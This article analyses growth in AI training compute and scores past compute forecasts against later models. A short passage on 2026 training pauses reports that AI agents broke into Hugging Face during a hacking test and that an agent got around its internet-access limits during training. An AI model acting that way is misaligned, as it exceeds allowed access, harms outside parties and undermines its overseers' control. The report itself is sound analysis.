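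Chips can also move between developers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals can quickly give a company enough chips for a record training run. But these chips came from xAI, which trained Grok 4 in the largest known run, so the deal may have raised Anthropic's chance of setting a record while lowering xAI's.

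### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also leave their chips unused on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

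Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause by 25 September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI said the pause covered training "with tool-use (defined broadly)", so the pause may not have applied to ordinary pre-training, which involves no tools.

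On a trend of 5x a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 6% smaller. A three-month delay makes it a third smaller, and a one-year delay makes it a fifth of the size. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the trend line shifts to the right but keeps its slope. The developer may catch up, because new chips keep arriving during the pause. A lasting slowdown would require repeated pauses, or safety checks that take longer as models become more capable.

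Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training in these months, and another developer could still have set a record. Even a three-month delay at every company would reduce the compute of the largest run by a factor of 1.5, which is well within the error of a good estimate.

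## How published compute forecasts have fared

Few people have forecast how much training compute would be used by a specific date. More often, someone measured a past trend and readers extended it. These extended trends should be scored separately from explicit forecasts, because a trend can stop even if it was measured correctly.

### The 3.4-month doubling

The best-known case is OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind published the program in October 2017, and GPT-4 followed 65 months later. If the trend had continued, compute would have grown about 550,000-fold in that time, to 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 4,200 times less.

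OpenAI's forecast was cautious enough to be hard to get wrong. OpenAI wrote only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough economic reason to pay for it. Startups were designing AI chips, and researchers could combine several of the new methods for using more chips. Most neural-network computing also went into serving users, so companies could redirect some of it to training. But OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, and physics to limit their efficiency.

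OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a bolder forecast. Carey quotes him telling a US House committee in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware. Five more years at that pace would have meant growth of about 200,000-fold. The record for training compute rose far less, about 130-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, or 3,200-fold from GNMT, which held the record in 2018 by Epoch AI's current figures.

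Much of the 4,200-fold gap comes from starting the extrapolation at AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the trend line. Lohn and Musser calculated that the line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020. Traced back at the same growth rate, the line was at only about 34 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero used 55 times the trend value. Extending the line itself would have given a forecast of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for March 2023, which is still 77 times too high.

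Using Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, reverses the result. Compute then doubles every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and extending that trend to March 2023 gives only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Lyzhov's check

In April 2021, Alex Lyzhov published the first prominent challenge, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. By his count, the compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. A model on the trend line in April 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

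No such model appeared that year. GPT-4 came out two years later and used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in December 2023. Lyzhov was therefore right that the 3.4-month doubling was over.

Lyzhov also described what he saw as a severe slowdown in scaling, which has proved less accurate. Since 2020, training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year. In the discussion below the post, he passed on a suggestion from the writer gwern that disruptions to supply and demand were partly responsible and might be temporary. Growth did resume, but that doesn't show what caused the pause.

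The comments also contain a dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program from 2019. An earlier calculation had put its training compute high enough to keep it roughly on OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov got a twelfth of that:

| | Agents | Days | TPUs per agent | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier calculation | 600 | 14 | 16 | 50% | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Lyzhov | 12 | 44 | 32 | 33% | 2.0 × 10^23 |

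DeepMind's first announcement stated that the "league" of agents ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent. The earlier calculation assumed that all 600 agents trained for the full 14 days. Lyzhov thought the agents had trained one after another, and he took his own numbers from DeepMind's later scientific paper.

Two years later, the commenter Robi Rahman pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips, and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. Repeating the calculation with the speed of a single TPU v3 chip gives about the same figure. The highest estimate is therefore 40 times the lowest. OpenAI's trend still held in 2019 if the highest estimate is right, but if the lowest is right, AlphaStar used less than half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

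### When cost would end the trend

Carey had asked in July 2018 how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. He then compared that with what the richest buyers could spend:

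| Buyer | Most it could spend on one experiment | When the trend reaches that |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon or Google | $20 billion, about a year's research budget | Early 2022 to early 2023 |
| US government | $200 billion, 1% of GDP | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| US government, if computing became 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | Late 2026 to late 2028 |

(One step in his footnotes treats the years needed for a tenfold rise as if they were the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings the first two dates forward by three to six months.)

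These were upper limits. Carey wrote that the trend might stop sooner, and it did, long before companies ran out of money to continue it. If costs had followed his trend line, a record training run in May 2020 would have cost between $225 million and $460 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost about $2 million, one ten-thousandth of what Carey thought a large company could spend.

Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 using Google's cloud prices. They calculated when one training run on the trend line would cost as much as some famous projects:

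| Project | Cost | Trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (US laser fusion laboratory) | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. This conclusion hardly depended on their inputs. For example, assuming that computing per dollar doubled every two years moved the latest date for the break by only 11 months. They also estimated that by December 2025 training a single model would require every accelerator in every data centre for three years, and that finding ten times as many chips would extend the trend by only one year.

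When a projected quantity grows more than tenfold a year, almost any assumed ceiling gives nearly the same date for the end of the trend. Such forecasts are less useful than they look, because that date is only the latest the trend could end.

Lohn and Musser's best evidence was that GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than a fifth of the 20,000 on the trend line. Their introduction nevertheless says that compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, almost without interruption, up to GPT-3. They were right that this rate couldn't last. They also advised policymakers to favour talent over computing power, because they expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on scale. They expected compute to keep growing at a slower rate, but it probably grew faster than they expected. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

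Lohn and Musser also made a rough guess at GPT-4's training compute that came close. They assumed the model would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, or 17.5 trillion, and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. That is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.9 times Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4.

The match looks accidental. The forecast used OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, published two months after the forecast, a model with 17.5 trillion parameters would need 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly a thousand times the forecast figure.

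### Cotra's budget for 2025

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when someone could afford to train "transformative AI". Two of her inputs, the price of computing and the most anyone would spend on a training run, together imply a forecast of training compute. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later compared her inputs with other people's predictions.

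Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which she thought would require spending to double about every six months. She also expected each dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which implies a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cotra's is the most accurate long-range forecast of the group, partly because two errors offset each other. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half of what she had assumed, but each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, two and a half times as much as she had assumed. She was still roughly right about how quickly budgets would grow. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of the largest runs doubled about every eight months.

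Cotra had warned that her hardware prices were the numbers "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and in 2022 she revised them. According to Hadshar, she had used Nvidia's V100, which was already being replaced by a chip that offered two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and utilisation had improved from about a third to perhaps a half. Multiplying the middle values gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, which raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. With the same $1 billion budget, the forecast becomes 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost eight times Grok 4's compute, so the corrections made the forecast less accurate even though each was sensible.

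The report's main conclusion looks wrong despite its good compute figures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up, but a date in the 2050s for human-level AI no longer seems plausible. One likely reason is algorithmic progress, the input Cotra spent the least time on. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, but Ho and colleagues later measured a halving time of about 8 months for language models.

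### The superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a low case of $10 million and a high case of $70 million. Combined with their forecast for the price of computing, that implies a training run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

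GPT-4 came close to that figure within five months of the tournament's end. At the end of 2024, the largest known training run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so the forecast for that date was too low by only a factor of two. Grok 3, released seven weeks later, had used 14 times the predicted compute.

The superforecasters' expectations for later years were much further off. Their answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest training run would grow about 9% a year, doubling every 8.4 years. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, this spending grew about 3x a year.

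Earlier forecasts influenced the arguments that Hadshar quotes. One forecaster repeated Lyzhov's calculation that a run on OpenAI's trend in 2021 would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, and inferred that costs had flattened out. Another cited Carey's estimate that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. Both points were sound objections to a 3.4-month doubling but poor reasons to expect almost no growth, because spending could grow much more slowly than OpenAI's trend and still multiply many times.

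Other forecasters pointed to a shortage of training text and to cost-cutting at technology companies. Bad data also influenced the forecasts. On one team, five of the eight people who forecast the price of computing had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

### Epoch AI's projection from GPT-3

In 2024, Epoch AI tested its own growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and 5x gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's training compute falls between the two.

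This was a weaker test than it sounds, because Epoch AI had fitted those rates to data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI acknowledged the problem. Its rates from data up to June 2020, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, lead to a much wider range:

| Growth from GPT-3 | Data up to | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models) | June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
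| 4x | May 2024 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | May 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x (frontier models) | June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Estimate for the largest run | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

A forecaster in 2020 who wanted to predict the compute of the largest training run would probably have used the growth rate for frontier models. That forecast would have been about three times too high for GPT-4 and almost six times too high for Gemini. The growth rate for notable models would have given a slightly closer forecast, even though it describes a different group of models.

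Models released after Epoch AI published are a fairer test of its forecast. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth and thought this range likely to hold in the near term. Growth at that rate from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would reach 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 falls within that range. But in January 2025, before Grok 3 appeared, the same forecast would have looked about five times too high. The match also depends on Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4, which is uncertain.

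### Forecasts that are still open

Epoch AI cautioned that new bottlenecks or breakthroughs could change its baseline. It later studied four possible obstacles: scarce training data, limited willingness to invest, power supply and chip production. For growth of 4x a year to last from Gemini 1.0 Ultra until the end of 2030, the largest training run would need about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,800 times Grok 4's compute. Results so far provide little evidence about whether growth will last that long, although chip supply could start to limit it several years earlier.

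Cost forecasts are easier to check. According to Epoch AI's account of their study, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4x a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so it was ahead of the forecast. The cost of the largest run would have to roughly double from there by 2027 to reach $1 billion.

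Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* looks further ahead, to a training run costing $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Cotra had treated 1% of GDP as the most anyone would spend. The study found that training costs grew about 3.1x a year from 2009 to 2022. At that rate, the cost of training Grok 4's successors would reach $233 billion around the end of 2030. At 2.4x a year, it would get there in the middle of 2032.

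After that point, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy. In 2022, Epoch AI expected that compute would then take substantially longer than 20 months to double. This forecast may be slightly too pessimistic. If price-performance kept rising 49% a year and budgets grew 3%, compute would double about every 19 months, close to its pace before 2010.

Cotra expected spending to slow much sooner. She forecast that it would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, doubling roughly every two years. Company accounts show little sign of such a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so spending on the largest training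 runs could be growing more slowly.

Slower compute growth should slow progress in capability if the two are closely linked. Whitfill and colleagues found that compute had historically grown 3x to 4x a year, and that METR's "time horizon" had grown at the same rate. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Since 2024, time horizons have grown roughly 10x a year without any matching acceleration in compute, so they track compute less closely than the older data suggested. They could track it more closely again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets.

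Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this forecast, because there is no public compute figure for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has also since raised its estimate for GPT-4.5, so a GPT-6 trained with 10^26 FLOP would have exceeded the old estimate but not the new one.

The prediction is probably right, since OpenAI had plenty of hardware. A tenth of the computing capacity it used at the end of 2025, running at 40% utilisation, could complete 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP (the newer estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute) in about five weeks.

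### Where the errors came from

Converted to FLOP, the forecasts that can be scored differ enormously in accuracy:

| Forecast or extrapolation | Date | FLOP | Divided by the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero | March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,200 |
| 3.4-month doubling, Lohn and Musser's line | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 77 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | End of 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
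| Cotra (2020) | 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 0.8 |
| Cotra's 2022 prices, same budget | 2025 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.6 |
| Epoch AI (2024), 4x to 5x from Gemini | July 2025 | 4.5–6.5 × 10^26 | 0.9–1.3 |

Cotra's five-year forecast started from what companies might pay, while the extrapolation of the 3.4-month doubling time ignored budgets. That is a reason to prefer her method, but one success in which two errors offset each other is weak evidence for it. The superforecasters also started from budgets, and they expected spending to almost stop growing.

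Some of the disagreement about cost came from differing definitions. Carey calculated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental price, but about $3 million at Google's own cost. Adding the earlier experiments brought his figure for the whole project to between $3 million and $10 million. Anyone comparing later runs with AlphaGo Zero could therefore find that costs had risen or fallen, depending on which figure they used.

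Secrecy also complicates scoring Cotra's forecast, which covered the largest run anyone had completed, including unpublished ones. In 2020 she put AlphaStar's compute at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and guessed that some company already had a private model with two to eight times as much. Scoring her forecast against Grok 4 assumes that no larger run had remained secret.

### How an error in the growth rate compounds

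If a forecast's starting figure is three times too high but its growth rate is right, every later projection is also three times too high. An error in the growth rate compounds each year. If compute actually grows by a factor of g per year and the forecast uses h, the projection after t years is wrong by a further factor of (h / g)^t.

Suppose that compute really grows 4x a year:

| Forecast growth per year | Forecast ÷ truth after 1 year | Forecast ÷ truth after 5 years | Years until compute really reaches the 5-year forecast |
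|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.75 | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| 5x | 1.25 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 7x | 1.75 | 16 | 7.0 |
| 11.5x (doubling every 3.4 months) | 2.9 | 200 | 8.8 |

A compute forecast can be wrong by a factor of hundreds in FLOP but by only a few years in timing. Carey estimated that simulating a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the trend would reach this level within three and a half years, by early 2022. At that point, the largest known run was still hundreds of times smaller than the trend required. Grok 4 came close to 6 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, about seven years after the forecast instead of three and a half.

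Even a well-measured growth rate produces a wide range of forecasts. Epoch AI's 90% range for the largest language models since 2020 is 4x to 6x a year, and after five years the upper rate gives 7.6 times as much compute as the lower. Growth rates measured over short periods are far less certain. For notable models between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI's range was 1.5x to 11.8x a year, which over five years becomes a 30,000-fold difference in compute.
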